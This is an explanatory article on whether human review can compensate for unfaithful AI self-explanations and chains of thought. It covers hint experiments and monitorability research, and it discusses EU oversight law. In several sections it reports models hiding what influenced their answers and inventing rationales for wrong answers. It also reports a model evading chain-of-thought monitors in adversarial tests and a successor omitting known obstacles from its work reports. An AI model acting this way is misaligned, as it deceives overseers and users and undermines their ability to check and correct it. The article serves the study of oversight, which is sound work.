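# Can human review make up for AI explanations that cannot be trusted?

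## What an AI model's explanation of itself is, and how often it misleads

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often explain in words why they gave an answer or took an action, such as rejecting a loan application or editing a computer program. This account is called a self-explanation. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer or action. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that these texts, which look like records of how the model arrived at its output, leave out something that changed the answer.

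A common response is to have people keep checking what the models produce. How much this can achieve depends partly on what the explanations tell the people checking.

### The basic terms

Suppose a firm uses a model to process expense claims, and its rules allow a dinner above £100 only if a client was present. An employee submits a receipt for £240 in an email that begins, "The finance director thinks this one is fine." The model approves the claim and writes, "The employee had a client meeting that afternoon and the receipt shows four diners, so the dinner counts as client entertainment." The firm's accountant then reruns the claim with the email's opening line deleted. This time the model refuses it, giving the reason that the receipt names no client.

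Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually produced the output. The explanation for the approval is highly plausible because it cites the right rule and real details from the claim. But it is not very faithful, since it omits the line about the director that tipped the decision. Any influence on the output that an explanation omits is hidden reasoning, whether or not the omission is deliberate.

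The accountant could not have discovered the problem by reading more carefully. She can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but whether it is faithful depends on how it relates to a computation inside the model that she cannot see. She learned that the director's line had influenced the model only because she ran the claim twice. The decision could still be right even if the explanation is unfaithful, since a client may well have been at the dinner.

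Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of interest, such as misconduct, from the chain of thought and other records. In the expense case, the property might be that the payment breaks the firm's rules. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the term broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The primer lists human review among the things monitoring can trigger.

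Human-in-the-loop review means that a person must examine an AI's output or action before it takes effect. If an AI proposes a firm's payments and an accountant must click "approve" before any money leaves, she is the human in the loop.

### What a reviewer can be reviewing

People use "review" for different activities. An accountant who approves outputs sees the claim, the model's decision and the short explanation, and accepts or rejects the payment. If she reads the reasoning, she also opens the chain of thought and looks for a bad step. An audit covers many cases at once. She might take a year of claims, separate those that mention a senior colleague from those that do not, and compare how often the model approved each group. The audit could reveal the influence of the director's line even if no explanation mentioned it, but it would come too late to stop the £240 payment.

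This division is based on what the reviewer examines. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the same field by when the review happens, into audits before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs, and investigation after an incident. Audits of past decisions, like the accountant's, don't fit neatly into either the first or the last of these categories, but they are what most organisations that only use a model can do.

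An accountant who opens a "reasoning" panel may be reading a rewritten version of the model's reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an observer might have by how close it is to the model's computation. The internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, are closest. The raw chain of thought is next, followed by a summary or filtered version that the provider releases in its place, and then the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A provider's summary may leave out the hedges and reversals in the raw chain, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for fidelity.

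### The hint experiment

Most figures on unfaithful explanations come from one experimental design, the paired test. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs that differ in one feature, to see whether that feature changes the output.

1. The experimenter puts a multiple-choice question to the model and records the answer, say B.
2. The experimenter picks one of the other options, say D, and adds a cue that points to it. A typical cue is a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The question itself stays the same.
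3. The model answers again. If the answer is anything other than D, the case drops out of the count. If it has moved to D, the experimenter concludes that the cue moved it.
4. For the cases that moved, a judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it mentions the cue.

The result is the share of switched cases in which the chain of thought mentions the cue. Because it counts only switched cases, it does not measure how often cues sway a model. A model that followed one cue in a hundred and never mentioned it would score zero, while a model that followed every cue and always mentioned it would score 100%.

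Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others included worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

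Those models wrote out their steps because a prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the design, with six types of cue, to two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases in which it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer can't treat a chain's length as a sign that it is complete.

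In a training experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the cues, and the models learned to do so. The models' chains of thought mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time, according to Young. They often contained an invented case for the wrong answer, the Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Making up an argument is a different failure from leaving out a cue. In the expense case, leaving out a cue would produce a true but partial account of why the dinner qualified, while making up an argument would mean citing a client meeting that never took place.

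Both models date from early 2025, and two models are weak evidence for a general rate. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from nine developers' families. His 41,832 runs used 498 questions and the same six types of cue, and produced 10,276 cases in which a cue changed the answer. The share of chains that acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

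So no single number describes how faithful AI explanations are. The rate also varies with the type of cue. Models acknowledged cues that suggested what somebody else believed, such as the director's line, in 53.9% of cases, but cues that invited them to stay consistent with an earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern is general, a reviewer will see bad influences far more often than innocent-looking ones, and will be more likely to miss an influence that looks innocent but is wrong.

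Young's most important result for human review is probably that keywords referring to the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers from the same runs. In the expense case, the chain might contain "the finance director has already cleared this" while the message to the accountant, which is what someone approving outputs sees, cites only the client-entertainment rule.

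Young takes the gap to mean that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it in the answer, but a keyword count can't show that. A final answer is short and addresses the question, so it would leave out most of the chain anyway. A keyword search also picks up chains that mention the cue only to compare it with a conclusion already reached. The difference is still large, and it means that the final answer, which is what most people read, is less informative than the chain. Asking the model afterwards does not easily fix this, because *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly answered such questions with unrelated reasons.

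### Does silence about a cue make an explanation false?

The hint experiment counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reject that inference in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a chain that omits the cue may be incomplete without being false. A language model's computation runs through billions of parameters at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences leaves most of it out.

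The expense claim is an example of what they mean. With the director's line in the email, the chain might read: "Client meeting that day. Four covers. Treat as client entertainment. Approve." Without the line, it might read: "No client on the receipt. Treat as a staff meal. Over the limit. Refuse." The line changes how the model classifies the dinner, and that classification decides the outcome. The chain never mentions the line, but it does show the classification.

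To test the idea, Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual finding with three small models and three kinds of cue: the professor's opinion, an answer placed in metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. At least 80% of the switched cases failed the test in every combination of model and cue, and nearly all failed when the cue was the metadata or the squares. They then examined the failing chains by other means.

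One test replaced the whole chain of reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the model had relied on the chain. By this measure, more than 20% of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful in many settings, and as many as 60% in one. A second test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. If the answer then changed, the step corresponded to something that mattered inside the model. For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models, at least half of the chains this test could assess contained such a step. Another model, gemma-3-4b, scored higher on the first test and lower on the second, so the two tests disagreed with each other as well as with the hint test.

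Zaman and Srivastava also asked what happens when a model gets more than one attempt. They drew 128 chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the cue. If *n* of the chains switched to the suggested answer and *c* of those mention the cue, that chance is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. For gemma-3-4b and the professor cue it came close to 0.9 at 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and for the metadata and the black squares extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign of incompleteness: the acknowledgement was available and simply did not make it into every chain.

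The formula also supports a less reassuring reading, because a high score over 16 attempts is compatible with a very low rate per chain. If 10 of 100 switched chains mention the cue, a single chain has a 10% chance of mentioning it, while a set of 16 has about an 84% chance of including at least one that does. A reviewer normally has only one chain. The original worry also remains for the metadata and black-square cues, where the results were flat.

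Zaman and Srivastava's causal result is harder to dismiss. They found that a written chain of reasoning can carry part of a cue's influence on the answer without ever naming the cue. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a cue's effect that passes through the chain from the part that does not. In the expense case, this would mean taking the chain the model wrote with the director's line present, attaching it to the claim without the line, and checking whether the model still approves. They do not claim that all chains are faithful, only that failing to mention a cue does not prove a chain unfaithful.

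An accountant cannot learn from an incomplete chain of reasoning, or from a false one, that the director's line swayed the model. But if the influence passed through the step "treat as client entertainment", she can check the diary to see whether there was a client. If the influence bypassed the text altogether, the chain contains no such step for her to check.

Nobody can settle the dispute by checking the measures against a model's actual reasoning, because for ordinary models nobody knows what that reasoning is. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that there is no gold standard without a known account of the model's underlying reasoning, and that every existing metric is a proxy. Even for a single proxy, Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up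 to 12.9 percentage points apart. For cues about other people's opinions, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

The hint test also looks for only one of the three kinds of failure that Davies and Bearman (2026) list in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, and no single test catches all three. The hint test looks for a chain that the model constructs to justify its answer after the answer is fixed. A chain can also serve as scaffolding, where writing the text gives the model room to compute but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers look for this by altering or removing parts of the chain. Finally, a chain can carry information in its exact wording that an ordinary reader would miss, which researchers call steganography. They look for it by paraphrasing the chain and checking whether performance drops.

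It is safest to read the 25% and the 39% only as the rates at which a chain of thought mentioned an influence that the experimenters had planted. They do not measure the share of explanations that are true, and they do not cover influences that the experimenters did not plant.

### Faithful and monitorable are different things

A reviewer rarely needs a full account of the model's computation. An accountant reviewing a payment, for example, needs to know whether it breaks the rules. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be very useful for this purpose without mirroring the computation, as long as its contents correlate with the behaviour the observer cares about.

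Suppose the chain leaves out the director's line but contains the sentence "the diary shows a day off, but approve anyway". It is an unfaithful account of why the model approved, since it omits the decisive influence, but it is an excellent warning that something is wrong with the payment. Now suppose the claim depends on a point of tax law, and the chain sets out exactly the steps the model followed, including a subtle legal error. That chain is faithful, but an accountant who does not know the law will pass it.

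Li and colleagues studied a model that analysed code for security flaws. When they interfered with a pattern inside the model that corresponded to its stated step of identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they interfered in random directions. This is some evidence, though not proof, that the written step reflected the model's computation. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the model's chain of reasoning, its final answer and the correct reference answer. The jury matched the human label on 42% of the analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect.

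In one of its errors, the jury accepted the model's claim that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. The overflow cannot occur in the way the model described, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two human experts rejected the analysis. The jury had the full claim to read but could not tell that it was wrong.

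The other study used hints from an authority, much like the director's line. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that had not. Seven different analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change, so the study could not verify that the chains were faithful. Li and colleagues stress that this does not show the chains were unfaithful. They add that a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success cannot be credited to the chains.

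Seeing the chain of thought may sometimes make violations harder to catch. Exame describes an AISI test in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations in a simulated security task. It missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account does not give the number of records or a reason for the higher miss rate, so the figures hold only for that setting. One possible reason is that a plausible chain of thought makes a bad action look sensible to the model checking it.

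### The state of things in late 2026

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described the chain of thought as an imperfect but promising means of oversight, and warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design and training decisions affect it. At first, the evidence was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that models had trouble controlling their chains of thought when instructed to, which suggested that they would also have trouble using them to mislead a monitor.

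OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI stresses in its *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary from the same day, that its findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which testers instruct the model to escape detection. Astra escaped detection more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Monitors that had access to Astra's actions did considerably better than monitors that had only its chain of thought. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text.

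The decline also appears under ordinary conditions, when Astra has not been told to evade. In the system card's tests of this, a second model answers a question about what Astra did, and OpenAI compares the answer with the known facts. When the second model saw only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, which often lack the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when the chains are longer. This problem is different from concealment. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning, so reviewers cannot check all the steps it took.

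In a few sets of tests, the gap remained even for long chains. One set consists of health questions to which the testers add a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers, however, cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear gain in faithfulness. Young had found that in open-weight models the final answer was a poorer source than the chain. Here the final answer improved while the chain got worse, so the relation between the two seems to vary from model to model.

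OpenAI still released Astra, reasoning that it respects security and safety restrictions more reliably than Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. This is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor will draw fewer flags for the same conduct. It is hard to judge how much this matters. OpenAI's tests indicate that many severe actions are visible without the chain of thought, and Astra scored better than Sol when monitors saw only its actions.

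Reports from other developers are mixed. Davies and Bearman compared three companies' disclosures up to mid-October 2026. They found that Google DeepMind called the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though the model's chain of thought remained legible and informative. Anthropic's published scores showed unfaithful reasoning in all its recent models, with some improvement in the more powerful ones. These are mostly the companies' own private tests, and their methods differ too much to allow a ranking.

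Later evidence suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indicators of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain it writes. Better basic training and some changes of architecture increased what models could do without a chain. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. OpenAI calls the indicators imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they grow more capable. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's own tests of new models showed many of the properties that make monitoring possible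 weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the summary, the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, and users read these reports.

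## The case for keeping human review while explanations are unreliable

If a model's explanation of its work can leave out what drove the result, the obvious precaution is to have a person check the work.

1. The system makes errors, and some of them are costly.
2. The system's explanations cannot certify that a given output is sound.
3. A person can catch some of the errors by other means.
4. A person can also stop or reverse an action, and can answer for it afterwards.
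5. So people should keep reviewing the system's outputs until they can trust its explanations.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that explanations cannot certify outputs. They call an explanation faithful only if its steps are sound by the standards of the field, its conclusion depends on those steps, and it omits nothing that mattered. This definition is stricter than the usual one because it requires good reasoning as well as accurate reporting.

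Chains of thought often don't accurately describe how a model reached its answer. In one illustration from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the perimeter of a triangle writes that the longest side is 16 cm, when it should be 13, and then adds 13 in a later step without noting the correction. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside them. Barez and colleagues also cite research by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

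The second premise holds even though, as Zaman and Srivastava point out, an incomplete chain of thought is not necessarily false. An explanation with gaps still cannot establish that an output is correct.

Barez and colleagues worry most about fields where mistakes are serious. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. About 24% built a model or dataset on chain of thought and presented it as a way to make the system interpretable. Among papers that used chain of thought, 16 of 42 on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous vehicles made such claims. These shares are rough because the counts are small and GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own sorting on only 83 of the 100 papers they checked by hand.

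For high-stakes use, they recommend against relying on a chain of thought without additional verification. They also call for stricter tests of faithfulness and for methods that tie the text to what happens inside the model. They do not say that a person must approve each output. In their proposals, people mainly use better tools, such as interfaces for opening and annotating individual steps, and user studies would measure whether these tools help people detect errors. Their recommendations therefore support the first two premises but leave open who or what should do the verification. Legislators have been more willing to assign it to people, as the European Union's AI Act does.

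The word "until" in the conclusion may also wrongly suggest that human review will one day be unnecessary. Barez and colleagues report that training models to explain themselves faithfully has had only partial success, and they leave open whether the obstacle is fundamental. Even if explanations accurately reported a model's reasoning, review would still be needed because that reasoning can still be wrong.

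### Why the reviewer needs independent evidence

Suppose the accountant reviews 1,000 claims that the model has approved, of which 50 break the rules, and the model has written an equally convincing explanation for every one. Before she reads an explanation, the chance that the claim is wrong is 5%. After she reads it, the chance is still 5%. The general rule is that a piece of evidence *E* changes the odds of an error by a ratio:

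$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}{P(\text{sound}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}{P(E\mid\text{sound})}$$

If convincing explanations accompany wrong approvals as often as sound ones, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

She then checks the office diary, which shows no client meeting for 40 of the 50 bad claims, and none for 38 of the 950 good ones, because people sometimes forget to log a meeting. If she flags all 78, she catches 80% of the bad claims (her detection rate) and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones (her false alarm rate). The diary alone has raised the chance that a flagged claim is wrong to just over half.

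Review makes up for an unreliable explanation only if the reviewer can catch errors using evidence that does not come from the explanation. The whole argument therefore depends on this independence condition. Real explanations are seldom as uninformative as the ones in the example, because a bad argument sometimes reveals that the answer is wrong. But the better a model is at defending its mistakes, the less its explanations help the accountant find them.

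An unreliable explanation can still help a reviewer find evidence. "The employee had a client meeting that afternoon" gives the accountant a fact to look up. Barez and colleagues describe a similar defence of chain of thought. A medical model might reach a diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook reasons. The doctor can check those reasons against the patient even though the model did not use them to reach the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations invite too much trust and can mask systematic bias. Checking the reasons works for a single patient whose symptoms contradict the diagnosis, but it does not help the doctor discover that the model treats patients from one clinic differently from the rest.

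Evidence can also look independent when it isn't. If the same model filled in the diary from the employee's email, the diary will repeat any errors in the email. Reviewers can also use AI to do the checking. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, an opinion article for the technology site The Next Web, McClune (2026) recounts a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An organisation that received such grades would have believed a person had made them.

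Even independent evidence may not be good enough to justify overruling an AI. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors. If their errors are unrelated, then among 100 patients both are right about 72, only DocBot is right about 18, only the doctor is right about 8, and both are wrong about 2. A doctor who overrules DocBot whenever she disagrees ends up with 80 correct diagnoses, 10 fewer than if she had always accepted its answer. To do better than 90, she must be able to tell the 8 cases where only she is right from the 18 where only DocBot is, perhaps by ordering another test. Her disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate further before overruling DocBot.

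The research that In-Mind summarises is consistent with this arithmetic. People working with an AI system rarely do better than the system alone, and when the system is more accurate than people, human involvement tends to lower its accuracy. These findings describe typical arrangements, in which the reviewer may not have had anything like the extra test.

### What review provides when it catches nothing

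An accountant who approves every claim detects no bad ones, but her review may still do some good. Suppose the £240 payment sits in her queue until Thursday. On Wednesday the finance director hears about the email and says he never saw the claim. Because the money has not moved, she can cancel the payment. If it had gone through, the employee's colleagues would know whom to complain to, and an auditor could look up who approved it and when.

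Human review provides delay, the power to stop, a responsible person and a record. In-Mind adds that people expect a human reviewer to consider their circumstances, explain the decision and listen if they contest it. It also warns that reviewers may not meet these expectations. A doctor without the authority to change DocBot's decisions gives patients no real way to challenge them, however reassuring her presence is.

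Most of these benefits do not require anyone to examine each output. A two-day hold on payments provides the delay, a cancel button provides the power to stop, and a log provides the record. Only accountability requires a person, who could be a manager responsible for the whole system. A firm that wants only these benefits can get them more cheaply without examining every output, and without implying that somebody has checked each claim. The case for examining every output therefore depends on reviewers detecting errors.

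### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some that employers use in hiring and some that the police use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to

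- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against contrary evidence;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

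The Act is much more specific about people's power to intervene than about how they should know when to use it. Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so it requires less than human-in-the-loop review. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

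The article comes closest to the independence condition with the word "separately", but it requires only two verifications, not a second source of evidence. If each of two officers catches 80% of false matches and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if both officers study the same blurred image beside the same confidence score, they may miss the same cases, and as many as 20% could get through.

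The wording of Article 14 does not stop a provider from offering the model's own explanation as the tool for interpreting its output. A regulator could object that such a tool does not let people interpret the output "correctly", but the article does not settle whether that objection is right.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its preamble states that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an unofficial copy of the Act, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The later date matches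 the end point in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

### The objection that people cannot do the job

The strongest criticism of rules like these came before them, in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms and help the companies that sell them and the agencies that use them avoid responsibility for the harm.

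Green has since made the same point about company systems. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a notice from the Ford School, his department at the University of Michigan, summarises his comments to the *Financial Times* on Google's Gmail service. He said the people who review account bans have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging them anyway.

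The point about legitimacy is the more damaging of the two, because it can apply even when review partly works. Suppose a firm's clerks wrongly approve 20 claims in every 1,000. The firm replaces them with a model that wrongly approves 50, and adds a reviewer to reassure its board. The reviewer catches 20 of the 50, so 30 bad claims now get through, up from 20. If the board would have refused the model without a reviewer, adding one has left the firm worse off.

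In-Mind reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. For this reason, it calls the AI Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve."

One reply is that some decisions are easier to review than others. Government algorithms often make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The reviewer cannot look up the answer when she decides, so she has little besides her own guess to compare with the algorithm's score. An accountant, by contrast, can consult a diary, and a programmer can run the program. Green himself mentions staff who overrode an algorithm's errors. In-Mind cites as a promising example a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of the decisions people made when an algorithm's scores were wrong. These cases suggest that review can sometimes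 work, though they do not show that it usually does.

A second reply is that Green does not want governments to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If nobody can show that the reviewers catch errors, the agency loses one of its grounds for adopting the system.

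This is a better argument for review than the one in the numbered premises. There, a bad explanation is a reason to add a reviewer, on the assumption that a person can catch some of the errors. Green would make the agency test whether the reviewer can do the job before relying on her. Test results for one model may not hold for its successor, and public approval suits a welfare agency better than a firm's expenses department. But a firm could still plant known errors among the expense claims and count how many its accountant finds.

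### Who takes the blame

One advantage claimed for human review is that a person can answer for the outcome. Green points out, however, that the operators of a system may take the blame for its failures. He cites Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the person at the controls absorbs the blame and protects the technology and those who built it.

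This could happen to the accountant. If a fraudulent claim came to light with her name on the approval, the vendor and her employer would both point out that a human made the final decision, without mentioning that she could not see the diary. McClune adds that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while working arrangements penalise that person. The accountant annoys her colleagues every week if she blocks payments, but if she lets them through she is in trouble only when something goes wrong.

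A reviewer should be blamed only for what she could control. If the accountant had the diary, enough time and the authority to refuse, it is fair to ask why she approved the claim. If the firm withheld any of these, whoever designed the review should have to answer instead. The duty under Article 26 to provide authority and support fits this approach. It would also help to record what evidence the reviewer had and how long she had to look at it, because a log that contains only her approval protects everyone else but leaves her open to blame.

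### People misreport their own reasons too

Some might say that this holds models to an unfair standard, since people often don't meet it either. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their decisions because they are unaware of what influenced them. In a more extreme case, studies of patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres found that the hemisphere that controls speech made up reasons for actions the other hemisphere had started. Barez and colleagues offer these as cautionary analogies and do not claim that language models think like people.

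Organisations still let people approve payments and sentence defendants, and they can do so because many of their safeguards work even when someone is sincerely wrong about her own motives. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, however certain she is that she would be fair. An examiner marks papers without seeing the names. These checks do not rely on the decision-maker's account of herself, so the human comparison supports the independence condition. However, some of them transfer to models better than others.

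| Safeguard for human decision-makers | How well it carries over to a model |
|---|---|
| Withholding irrelevant information | Well. A firm can delete the line about the director before the model reads the email. |
| Requiring receipts and other documents | Well, provided the model did not write them. |
| Comparing past decisions | Better than with people. A firm can rerun a case with one detail changed, while a person would remember the first version. |
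| A second opinion or an appeal | Only if the second judge has different weaknesses. Another copy of the same model may repeat the error. |
| A good track record | Partly. It may not hold for the next version of the model. |
| The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit | Poorly. Some person or company has to bear the consequences instead. |

Track records deserve particular caution with AI because the model can be replaced. After watching an accountant for ten years, a firm can partly predict how she will behave next month. When a firm replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with the less monitorable GPT-6 Astra, it had to start building that knowledge again.

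A model's errors can also spread further than one person's. A clerk who defers to directors mishandles only her own claims, and a colleague who is less inclined to defer may handle the next batch. If one model handles every claim in the firm, the same tendency affects them all. Safeguards that tolerate one person's occasional lapse may be too weak for an error that repeats thousands of times.

Reviewers also know much less about how models go wrong than about how people do. The accountant has worked with people all her life, and she can often tell when a colleague is tired, hurried or trying to please the boss. That experience is little help when a model writes 16, uses 13 without saying so, and presents the result as a tidy calculation.

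## What reviewers notice when they read the model's reasoning

A bad explanation can still help a reviewer if she can see that it is bad. Suppose the accountant reads that a dinner qualifies because of a client meeting, and two lines later that the employee was on leave that day. She now has a good reason to hold the payment. The value of reading explanations therefore depends on how often reviewers notice such faults and how often they report faults that aren't there.

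### An experiment with planted flaws

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured both rates. They took 400 moral situations, each a photograph with a short description, from a test set that labels the conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. For every situation they prepared two chains of thought, one ending in the labelled verdict and one in the opposite verdict. An AI model wrote the chains, and a second model and human annotators checked them for errors. The researchers left some chains clean and put a single flaw into each of the others:

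- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to deny its original claim, so that it clashed with the rest of the chain.
- For an invention, which they call a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description.

The readers were 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read one chain and said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

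| Chain | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions but only about 40% of the omissions. A reader can see a contradiction in the text and compare an invented detail with the photograph, but to notice an omission, they have to think of what the text left out.

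Agreement and trust rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). Both tended to be lower among people who reported an error. Readers who missed a planted flaw rated agreement at 4.08 and trust at 3.12 on average, close to the ratings for chains with no planted flaw. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully. Spotting an error could instead lead people to doubt the verdict.

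The results suggest that people judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. Only 4% of readers reported an error in an error-free chain when it ended in the labelled verdict, but 27% did when it ended in the opposite verdict, although the annotators had found nothing wrong with the reasoning. For chains with omissions, the rates were 31% and 48%. Most people have their own view of whether an action is wrong, and a verdict that conflicts with it makes them more suspicious of the reasoning. The accountant has no such view about whether a client came to dinner, so she would not have this reason to be suspicious.

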